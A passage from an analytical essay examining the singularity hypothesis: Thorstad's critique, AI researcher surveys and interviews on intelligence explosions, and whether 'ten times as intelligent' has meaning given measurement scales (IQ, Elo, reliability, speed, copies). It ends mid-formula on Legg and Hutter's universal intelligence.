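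The reader wasn't satisfied, because they thought the discontinuity occurs when humans stop being the most intelligent agents in the world and lose control of their fate. After that, they argued, nobody can foresee the outcome, whatever the growth curve looks like. In their view, if intelligence passed the human level and then grew exponentially for two hundred years, that would surely count as a singularity.

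Part of this disagreement is about the word "sustained", which can refer to a length of time or to an amount of growth. Thorstad means the second in his paper, since he requires high growth rates to continue as intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. If intelligence doubled about every seven hours, three days would be long enough for a thousandfold increase. World population, by comparison, grew only about sixfold in those two centuries, less than one order of magnitude.

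The remaining disagreement is about how far past humans the machines have to go. Thorstad's introductory description of the discontinuity sets no minimum distance, and the reader seems to be right about this. But Thorstad also lists the outcomes that proponents have in mind, such as machines that could upload every living person or make humanity extinct at will, and those would more plausibly require a very large lead.

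### Have defenders retreated?

On the podcast, Thorstad describes two reactions to his paper. Some people tell him that they, too, have lost confidence in the intelligence explosion and now worry about AI for other reasons. He has some sympathy with them. Others defend what he calls the "weak" singularity hypothesis, the view that AI will improve, but not at an accelerating rate, and will reach the human level without exceeding it by orders of magnitude. He doesn't object to people making that claim, but he says it needs an entirely separate discussion. He also says its defenders cite nobody for the definition, because until very recently everyone agreed on the one Eden and colleagues gave in 2012.

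He is right about acceleration. Eden and colleagues' 2012 criterion required both acceleration and a discontinuity, so a view with neither is a different view. The criterion gives much less support to the rest of his definition, because it doesn't mention a hyperbola or a factor of a thousand. Muehlhauser and Salamon defended an intelligence explosion the same year without specifying either. Defenders therefore have a published precedent for dropping the hyperbola, but not for dropping acceleration.

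Walsh's article is further evidence that milder versions are not new. Walsh wrote in 2016 that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and since he was attacking the hypothesis, he had no reason to make it easier to defend. But he names no one among the "many", just as Thorstad gives no count for his "most". The hypothesis Walsh attacks also still has intelligence growing exponentially and quickly exceeding the human level by orders of magnitude. His article is therefore evidence that proponents already argued for a milder curve, but not that they argued for the version without acceleration that annoys Thorstad.

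In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that he isn't sure anyone working in the field believes the other extreme, that a quantity will actually rise to infinity in finite time. Proponents of hyperbolic models claim only that a hyperbola could fit a substantial part of the path better than equally simple curves such as exponentials, and could help explain why growth is so fast. Ord also objects to treating "super-exponential" and "hyperbolic" as the same thing, as Thorstad did on the podcast.

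So a critic who attacks a literal infinity is probably arguing against a claim nobody makes. This doesn't undermine Thorstad's main objection, that fast growth is unlikely to last through several orders of magnitude, because it applies even to growth that follows a hyperbola only for a while.

Thorstad names no one when he accuses defenders of retreating to a weaker claim, and showing a motte and bailey requires a person who holds both claims. He gives a better example later in the interview. Some people tell him they can worry about existential risk without believing in a singularity, because they rely on the "time of perils", the idea that the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is high now but will fall by four or five orders of magnitude if humanity survives the present danger. When he asks what will reduce the risk that much, they answer that AI will become so intelligent,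 so quickly, that it can deal with all the other risks. Anyone who argues this way disowns the strong claim and then relies on it. Thorstad is reporting his own conversations, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they do suggest a useful check. When a defender states a weak version, one can ask which version their later conclusions need.

### What AI researchers were asked

Researchers' opinions depend a great deal on which version someone puts to them. The most widely used survey question comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), part of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, presents the argument roughly as follows:

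1. Suppose AI systems do nearly all research and development.
2. Improvements in AI then speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI.
3. In less than five years, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than an order of magnitude faster.

The survey asks how likely it is that the argument is "broadly correct". In 2023, 299 researchers answered.

| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers |
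|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Fewer than a third of respondents considered the argument likely, and nearly half considered it unlikely. The same figures can sound more favourable when reported another way: 53 percent gave the argument a probability above 40 percent. Thorstad's working paper summarizes the 2016 result the same way, with "over half" above 40 percent. The summary is accurate, but that group includes people who thought the chances were about even.

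The order of magnitude in the question refers to the speed of technological progress, not to machines a thousand times as intelligent as humans, and the last step is only that the loop "could" have this effect. If a company ran millions of copies of an AI system no more intelligent than a good human researcher, and technology advanced ten times as fast as a result, the argument would be correct even though no machine had surpassed human intelligence. Thorstad calls the question a "weakened form" of the intelligence explosion argument. He still cites it as evidence that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis, but it doesn't show that they endorse his version.

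AI Impacts asked other respondents two related questions, both on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first question was whether global technological improvement would then increase dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was a 20 percent chance within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The second was whether there would be machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty.

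The second question is closer to what proponents claim, but the survey counts a system as "vastly better" if it is either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. A machine only as capable as a human professional would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. Even under this generous definition, the typical respondent thought it possible but unlikely that machines would overtake humans very rapidly.

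AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at six leading venues. They gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of existing by 2042. That date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. These are forecasts of when machines will match humans, and someone can expect that soon without expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

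The survey also shows how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2098, 56 years later than their corresponding date for high-level machine intelligence. The two milestones sound almost the same, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large. Answers about the intelligence explosion could easily be just as sensitive to wording.

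It is also unclear which way the sample leans. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The latest AI Impacts survey, by contrast, says that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. Interviews from 2025 suggest that these researchers are the most likely to take an intelligence explosion seriously.

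### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

The paper contains two definitions of an intelligence explosion. In both, AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs humans. The table of terms describes the result as "exponential growth in AI capabilities", while the appendix with the interview questions describes it as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". The second definition is much stronger, because capabilities that doubled every ten years would be growing exponentially, yet people might have no trouble keeping up.

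Only two of the participants clearly dismissed the idea of AI systems improving themselves recursively, and 17 described a similar path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research on their own. Explosive growth was more controversial. Field and colleagues found scepticism about it on technical grounds in 16 of the 25 transcripts. Eleven participants mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned limits on data. Many also expected that coming up with good research ideas, or recognising them, would be harder for AI than running experiments.

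Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, one company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and another participant said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. Participants also pointed out that strong believers tend to move from universities to the companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reasons to exaggerate. A researcher's affiliation therefore helps predict their view but is weak evidence of whether that view is correct.

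The sample is too small and too selectively recruited to estimate what AI researchers in general think. Seven of the 25 were chosen because they had written about self-improving AI or closely related work, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. Field developed the coding scheme alone, and the research team used an AI system, Claude, to classify participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful as a record of people's reasons for their views, and they show that someone can accept the feedback loop and still doubt the explosion.

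A newer poll shows how a mild definition changes researchers' answers. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent said this ability already exists, and only 3 percent said it never will. The sample is small, and the definition doesn't specify how fast or how far the AI improves.

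### Three versions of the claim

No single sentence can be faithful to all of these people. Three can come close, each adding something to the one before:

1. The feedback claim: AI systems do a growing share of AI research, this speeds up progress in AI, and the better systems that result contribute more to the next round.
2. The overtaking claim: this feedback is strong enough that, within years of matching human researchers, AI systems far surpass the most capable people at almost all intellectual work. Human fate then depends largely on how people and these systems interact.
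3. The super-exponential claim: during this process, the intelligence of AI systems grows at a rising percentage rate, and it continues to do so through several orders of magnitude.

Nearly all the proponents hold the feedback claim or something close to it, and so do many people who doubt the rest, including most of the sceptics that Field and colleagues interviewed. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover cases where humans still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon fizzle out. One of his examples of partial automation is AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks. Walsh said deep learning had not improved its own methods, and this is a small case of it doing so. The feedback claim by itself implies no break in history, so it is not yet a singularity hypothesis by the criterion of Eden and colleagues.

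The overtaking claim is the closest to Vinge's and Yudkowsky's views. Thorstad in effect attributes it to Bostrom too, reading him as arguing that a takeoff lasting years or less is highly likely. Muehlhauser and Salamon hold it if "fairly rapidly" means years. Chalmers calls "within years" a reasonable reading of his argument but commits himself only to decades, and Loosemore and Goertzel would still speak of an explosion if it took a century. The overtaking claim doesn't need a numerical scale of intelligence, because "far surpass" requires only that the machines be clearly and greatly better.

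Few people have committed to the super-exponential claim. Yudkowsky came closest in his 1996 essay, and by 2013 he was treating the shape of the curve as an open question. Solomonoff and Bostrom built models in which growth is hyperbolic, but Bostrom's was an illustration. Kurzweil accepts super-exponential growth for technology as a whole, and Loosemore and Goertzel accept the orders of magnitude without the super-exponential curve. Ord considers a super-exponential phase plausible but doesn't say how many orders of magnitude it would cover. Thorstad's published definition falls between the overtaking claim and the super-exponential claim, because it requires growth of several orders of magnitude but allows that growth to be exponential.

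## When it makes sense to say "ten times as intelligent"

In both Thorstad's definition and the super-exponential claim, machine intelligence grows by orders of magnitude. Both rest on the assumption that one machine can have ten times as much intelligence as another, just as one rope can be ten times as long as another. People can compare lengths this way because of how they measure them. Test scores, chess ratings and many other measures of ability work differently.

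### Rankings, differences and multiples

In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensations, such as the loudness of a sound. By 1940 its 19 members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens suggested counting any rule for assigning numbers to things as measurement, and then asking what kind of scale the rule produces. Three kinds matter here:

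- An ordinal scale gives only a ranking. One of Stevens's examples is the hardness of minerals. Any other numbers in the same order would do just as well, so one could square them all and lose nothing.
- An interval scale also has meaningful differences, but its zero is a convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are on interval scales.
- A ratio scale has meaningful differences and a true zero, as length and weight do. The only free choice is the unit, such as inches or feet.

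Suppose a room warms from 10°C to 20°C. The Celsius number doubles, but the Fahrenheit number rises only 36 percent, from 50 to 68. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the rise is about 3.5 percent, from 283 to 293. So "twice as warm" describes the Celsius number and not the room. Comparisons of temperature differences, however, are the same on all three scales. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees.

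Growth rates have the same problem, because a percentage is a ratio. If an object starts at 1°C and its Celsius temperature doubles every hour, that temperature grows exponentially, at a steady 100 percent an hour. In Fahrenheit, the increase is 5 percent in the first hour, and the percentage rises every hour, reaching 64 percent in the sixth. Someone with a Fahrenheit thermometer could therefore report a rising growth rate solely because of where that scale places zero.

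Statisticians have criticized this way of classifying scales. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in designing statistical software and think it ignores decades of progress in data analysis. The point about multiples holds whoever is right. Adding the same number to two unequal quantities changes their ratio, so a ratio means something only if the zero isn't arbitrary.

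### What an IQ score measures

IQ was originally a quotient. As *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* recounts, William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a person's mental age by their actual age, and Lewis Terman's Stanford-Binet test of 1916 expressed the result as a percentage. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child does equally well on the test, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old would score 150.

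This is a legitimate ratio of ages, because age has a true zero. But an eight-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old doesn't necessarily have 50% more intelligence than a typical eight-year-old. The quotient also fails for adults, because test performance doesn't keep rising with age. A 40-year-old who performed like a typical 20-year-old would score 50, even if most 40-year-olds performed the same way. To score 1,000, the 40-year-old would need a mental age of 400.

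Modern tests compare people with others of the same age instead. Test publishers give the test to a large sample and convert the results to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. The score is essentially a rank. For example, a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, which puts someone in roughly the top 2 percent.

Ten times the average IQ would be 1,000, which is 60 standard deviations above the mean. On a perfect bell curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high, and the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of around 195. A score of 1,000 is therefore a rank in a population that could never exist, and we can't infer from it what a machine with that score could do. An IQ of zero is also a rank, 6.7 standard deviations below the mean, and isn't defined as an absence of intelligence.

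The multiples also depend on the mean and standard deviation the publishers chose. If they had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, a person who now scores 130 would score 700. The same performance would then be 40 percent above average instead of 30.

The intelligence researcher Richard Haier made this argument against studies that claimed to raise intelligence through short courses of mental training. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014), he writes that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. He also calls IQ an interval scale, which is hard to reconcile with the second remark, because equal differences in score on an interval scale should represent equal differences in intelligence.

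In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) go further and call IQ scores ordinal at best. They point out that giving tests the same mean and standard deviation doesn't make the scores interval measures. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. A later table of his, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists standard scores under interval scales with a question mark. Nobody in this dispute thinks IQ is a ratio scale.

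Stevens also explained why psychologists seldom needed a true zero for intelligence. People's intelligence varies little compared with how much they all have, so a tester can rank them without defining zero intelligence. Everyday temperatures likewise vary little compared with their distance from absolute zero, so people can compare them without knowing where it is. This is a good reason to ignore zero when comparing people, but not when assessing a machine far outside the human range.

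A ratio scale of intelligence may still be possible. Stevens himself worked on the sone scale of loudness, which researchers built by asking listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones, and he considered it a proper ratio scale. Haier says that no such scale exists yet for intelligence. He describes a proposal by the psychologist Arthur Jensen to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds, which do have a true zero. But that scale would measure speed, and Chalmers doesn't count a faster mind as a more intelligent one.

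### Ten-to-one odds at chess

Chess ratings have a ratio measure behind them, even though they look like another scale without a true zero. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the stronger player is D points ahead, the odds are 10^(D/400) to 1 in their favour, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points means 100 to 1.

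Ord explains that an Elo rating is just the logarithm of a more fundamental quantity, with some constants added to make the numbers look like those of an older rating system. The quantity comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each player a strength such that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. Suppose a chess program starts at 2,000 points and gains a steady 50 points a year:

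| Year | Elo rating | Strength (year 0 = 1) | Expected score against the year-0 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2,400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 2,800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The rating rises linearly. The strength grows exponentially, by about 33 percent a year, or a factor of ten every eight years. The expected score flattens as it approaches 100 percent. Someone could use this program as an example of linear progress, exponential progress or diminishing returns, and the figures would be correct each time. Ord complains that papers describe progress in chess AI as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally call it exponential.

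The factor of ten in this table is a real ratio, but of odds. It doesn't mean that the program looks ten times as many moves ahead or understands the game ten times as well, and it applies only to chess. Even within chess, other ratios are possible. Ignoring draws, a player who wins single games at odds of 10 to 1 wins best-of-three matches at odds of about 42 to 1. If chess players had always rated one another by matches, they would call the same player about 42 times as strong. Anyone who says "ten times as intelligent" would likewise need to explain what the ten counts and argue for counting it.

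### No agreed quantity and no agreed numbers

Walsh raised the problem of scale for the singularity hypothesis in 2016, noting that exponential growth in intelligence is linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. He called this a quibble and assumed that there is some "appropriate and reasonable scale" on which the growth would be exponential.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) put the same point first when they summarize his case in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, a survey of research on the safety of human-level AI. They call his arguments "far from conclusive", but the replies they describe address his other objections. For example, they answer his doubt that faster thinking makes a mind more intelligent by suggesting that AI might have better mental representations as well as more speed. Even if that is right, it leaves open what scale to use.

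The point seems more serious than a quibble. In Walsh's example of diminishing returns, the machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. If we replace each score x with 1/(2 − x), the scores become 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling with every generation. The order of the machines hasn't changed, so a ranking alone can't settle which description is right. Critics who predict diminishing returns therefore have to defend a scale, just as proponents who predict exponential growth do.

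Ord separates two problems. The widely recognized one is that people don't agree on what intelligence is. AI researchers mostly avoid the question by testing many capabilities separately. For each one, they give a system a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and record the share it solves. But some researchers think intelligence is something other than these capabilities. François Chollet argues that it is the ability to learn new capabilities efficiently. On his view, a system that needs a million examples to learn a game is less intelligent than one that needs ten, even if they end up playing equally well.

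Comparing systems by their capabilities still requires some way to combine those capabilities into one ranking, and the ranking can depend on the scale used. Suppose system X scores 90 and 40 on two benchmarks, while system Y scores 64 on both. X is ahead on average, by 65 to 64. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order on each benchmark the same but puts Y ahead on average, by 8.0 to 7.9. Stevens warned that averages are reliable only to the extent that equal steps on the scale are really equal, and on an ordinal scale nobody knows whether they are. The same problem applies to the bundle of a hundred tests that Thorstad was willing to accept in place of general intelligence.

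Ord's other problem, which is much less widely recognized, is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them. The same progress could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, or show increasing returns on one and diminishing returns on the other. He adds that people often say little about which scale is more natural, or whether that question has an answer.

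### What stays the same on a different scale

Ord does find one property that survives many changes of scale, which is whether growth is singular. Growth is singular if the measure passes every finite level before some date t\*. Let A be some measure of a system's intelligence, and let B be its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, at a rate of kA, then B grows at the constant rate k, so the shape of the curve depends on the measure. But if growth in A is singular, growth in B is too, because B passes any level M when A passes e^M, and A does that before t\*. The same reasoning works from B to A.

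For example, when the hyperbola 10/(10 − t) reaches 10, 100 and 1,000, its base-10 logarithm reaches only 1, 2 and 3. The logarithm looks far less dramatic, but it also grows without limit as year 10 approaches, so taking logarithms changes the heights on the graph without changing the date of the singularity.

Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. If growth is singular on one of two similar measures, it is also singular on the other. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so a researcher can use either to determine whether a model of self-improvement is singular.

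Super-exponential growth does not carry over in this way. The function 2^(t²) is super-exponential, but its logarithm to base 2 is t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. Between years 1 and 2, t² grows by 300 percent, from 1 to 4, but between years 10 and 11 it grows by only 21 percent. Changing the scale can also make growth faster. If a measure t rises by one point a year, 2^t grows exponentially and 2^(2^t) grows super-exponentially. Without an agreed scale, anyone who can show steady progress can present it as super-exponential.

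This makes the result less useful than it first seems. The property that a change of scale preserves is growth to infinity by a finite date, which perhaps nobody in the field expects. Over any finite stretch, some change of scale will turn any smoothly rising curve into any other. The result is therefore much more useful for mathematical models, where one can follow a curve to its limit, than for real data, which are always finite.

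Some pairs of measures aren't similar at all. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. He compares it with reliability, the percentage of answers that the system gets right. To put numbers on the comparison, suppose that a system gets 10 percent of its tasks wrong at first, and that its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. Counting in tasks instead of hours gives the following:

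| Year | Error rate | Reliability | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | no finite value |

Reliability rises in a straight line, while the number of tasks per failure rises along a hyperbola and reaches infinity in year 10, when the system stops making mistakes on tasks of this kind. Perfect reliability is rare in practice but, as Ord says, neither impossible nor paradoxical. The conversion from reliability to tasks per failure is the same one that turned Walsh's stalled series into a doubling one. In both cases, the new score is one divided by the distance left to the ceiling. Engineers make this change of scale all the time, so it is not just a mathematical trick.

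Ord compares this with a confusion in physics. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that had a singularity at its event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was an artefact of his coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre. A measure of intelligence, especially a narrow one, can also produce a singularity that is only an artefact. A system might never fail at a test's tasks and still be worse than people at many things the test leaves out. Ord thinks the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, has roughly this weakness.

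### Which parts of the hypothesis need a scale

Much of the claim that machines will overtake humans requires only a ranking. People who agree on how to rank machines and humans will agree on whether a machine is ahead of the most capable person and when it got there, even if they use different numbers. Changing the intelligence scale also doesn't change how long it takes to go from matching human researchers to surpassing everyone, because that is measured in calendar time.

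Good's machine beats every human at every intellectual activity, so his version doesn't require combining different abilities into one ranking. How we weight the abilities matters only when a machine is better at some things and worse at others. "Far surpass" means a bit more than ranking higher, but people can explain it without a number, for instance by describing problems that the machines solve easily and the best human experts can't solve at all.

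Chalmers's definition of AI++ is more demanding. His mouse example compares two differences in intelligence, so it requires something like an interval scale from mice to superintelligence. The scale doesn't need a true zero, so someone could accept his definition and still think that "a thousand times as intelligent" is meaningless.

"Ten times as fast" can have a clear meaning even where "ten times as intelligent" doesn't, because lengths of time have a true zero. Ord considers a case in which human researchers alone would have made progress along some curve A(t), and AI help turns it into A(10t), so each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. This is true on every scale for measuring AI's level, since it only compares the dates on which AI reaches the same level with and without the help. Ord thinks such a speed-up could be dangerous even though the shape of the curve stays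 the same. It would be hard to measure, because nobody can observe the progress humans would have made alone.

The choice of scale causes the most trouble for claims about the shape of the growth curve. Whether progress is exponential or super-exponential, and whether returns diminish, depends on the measure. So does whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds, because it compares proportional gains. Acceleration also depends on the measure, which is a problem because it is part of the usual definition of the hypothesis. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily and someone who expects it to accelerate might be predicting the same machines on the same dates. They can't tell whether they disagree until each names the quantity they have in mind.

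Orders of magnitude require a ratio scale, and nobody has one for intelligence. The super-exponential claim requires growth of several orders of magnitude at a rising percentage rate, so it has no definite meaning when applied to intelligence itself. Its defenders would have to restate it for some quantity with a true zero, then explain why a thousandfold increase in that quantity would have the consequences they expect from a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

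## What an order of magnitude means for each proposed quantity

In 1972 the best computer chips had about 3,500 transistors, the switches that carry out calculations. By 2022 the best had 114 billion, roughly 33 million times as many. Thorstad asks whether computers also became 33 million times more intelligent, and he expects many readers to find this implausible. He argues that anyone who claims they did must say which notion of intelligence makes the claim true. They must also explain how intelligence in that sense supports the rest of their view. For instance, they might need to explain why more of it would bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI systems, or why a machine with a thousand times the human amount would have the "godlike powers" that some proponents expect.

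The view being criticized isn't entirely a straw man. According to *Summary*, Bostrom used trends in hardware and software to suggest that the intelligence of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months. At that rate, it would increase ten-billionfold in fifty years.

Thorstad thinks intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But a linear gain in a chess or Go rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning, so his claim about slow growth depends on the choice of scale too. He asks his opponents for a measure that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning are such a measure, but they meet only his demand for a clear meaning, because nobody has shown that better odds at chess make a machine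 better at designing machines.

Effective compute is a modern measure related to the transistor count. It combines the amount of computing hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year. They leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or far more slowly.

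Some claimed multiples of intelligence may measure little more than compute. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The quotation gives no unit, but Kurzweil reached a similar figure in his 2005 book by adding up computing capacity. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would grow a billionfold in nine years, but that wouldn't settle whether anyone had become a billion times as intelligent.

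### Ten times as fast

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways for a system to be superhuman. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. "Ten times" has a clear meaning for speed and the number of minds. Bostrom explains quality through examples, such as the gap between humans and other animals, and gives no unit for it.

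A machine that thinks like a good researcher but ten times as fast does ten years of thinking in one year. It won't necessarily make ten years of progress, because it may have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting. At ten times the speed, the thinking takes 0.9 months and the waiting still takes one, so the project goes about five times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would go only ten times as fast, because the waiting would still take a month.

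In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter argues that a rapid increase in computing resources, which he calls a speed explosion, doesn't have to be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world. If the minds and their surroundings speed up equally, the minds notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions until they run short of information. If only the surroundings speed up, the minds get more information for each decision but less time to consider it.

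Speed also can't improve on perfect play. Hutter points out that in a world with only tic-tac-toe games, players could become a million times faster without ever playing better than the best strategy. Most real problems leave plenty of room for improvement, and many AI algorithms give better answers with more computing time. Hutter therefore finds it hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence, although Chalmers stipulates one.

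Chalmers gives an example in which both speed and intelligence grow. Each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four calendar years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast, a gain of three orders of magnitude, but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. They would need 73 generations to become a thousand times as intelligent, and by then their speed would have grown by about 22 orders of magnitude.

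### Ten times as many

Developers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than one for every person on Earth.

It is much less clear what all those copies would achieve. Hutter notes that adding more minds doesn't make any of them more intelligent. A larger society might invent more each year, and one could regard it as a single mind, as people sometimes do with an ant colony. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

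A more specific dispute concerns copies of AI researchers. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the hypothesis against critics such as Thorstad and assume by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that newly hired humans bring different ideas and backgrounds, while copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about a laboratory that can duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. He argued that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. The reader agreed that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

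They may both be right, for different numbers of copies. Developers could also train the copies on different things, which would make them less alike. The reader also raised a harder objection, that running five instances of a chatbot might not lead to ideas five times as good. More copies mean more attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a difficult insight, a thousand attempts have about a 63 percent chance of producing it at least once. But more attempts won't help if the insight is beyond the system altogether.

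Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by the size of the human team it can outperform. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must take at most about a tenth of the time. This sets a clear standard without requiring a scale of intelligence. But a machine that met it wouldn't have to be tens of thousands of times as intelligent as one expert, just as Kasparov wasn't tens of thousands of times as intelligent as his opponents.

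### What "2–3 orders of magnitude" counts

Loosemore and Goertzel are Thorstad's clearest example of proponents who expect such multiples. Their article sets a minimum target of general intelligence "2–3 orders of magnitude" above the human level. They explain this figure in terms of rates of discovery, so it refers to discoveries per unit of time rather than a scale of intelligence.

Their imagined AI scientist needed one day to develop the theory of relativity. Albert Einstein finished school in 1896 and published special relativity almost nine years later, in 1905. A mind exactly like his, running a thousand times as fast, would have needed a little over three days. That is close enough to one day to suggest that speed could account for most of the difference.

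A thousandfold rate of discovery has a definite meaning as long as the machine makes the same discoveries humans would have made, only sooner. It would have obvious consequences if experiments kept up. But it doesn't imply the machine can think of anything a human never could. Their article is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems for Thorstad's claim that most advocates envision a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

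Other texts use the phrase without explaining which quantity it refers to. A forum post, *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, repeats a summary by Yudkowsky in which superintelligence means "minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human", but the summary doesn't give a unit of power.

### Formal definitions of intelligence

Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt a definition from Yudkowsky, in which intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used. If two agents achieve equally good results and one of them uses fewer resources, that one seems to be acting more intelligently. In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power in bits. One ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. Then:

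optimization power = −log₂(fraction)

intelligence = optimization power / resources used

An agent exerts 10 bits of optimization power when it gets an outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities, and about 20 bits when the outcome is in the best millionth.

The meaning of "ten times as intelligent" depends on which resource is in the denominator. Suppose machine A reaches a certain result in one hour on 1,000 watts, and machine B reaches the same result in ten hours on 20 watts. A is ten times as intelligent as B if the resource is time, but B is five times as intelligent as A if the resource is energy.

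A more serious problem with using this ratio for the singularity hypothesis is that it can give a higher score to the system that achieves less. A system that exerts 10 bits with one unit of resources scores 10, while a system that exerts 40 bits with ten units scores 4. The second system has hit a target about a billion times smaller, which seems much more relevant to whether it could outmanoeuvre people. An efficient system also doesn't necessarily do better with ten times the resources.

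In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed a measure called universal intelligence. Informally, it is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

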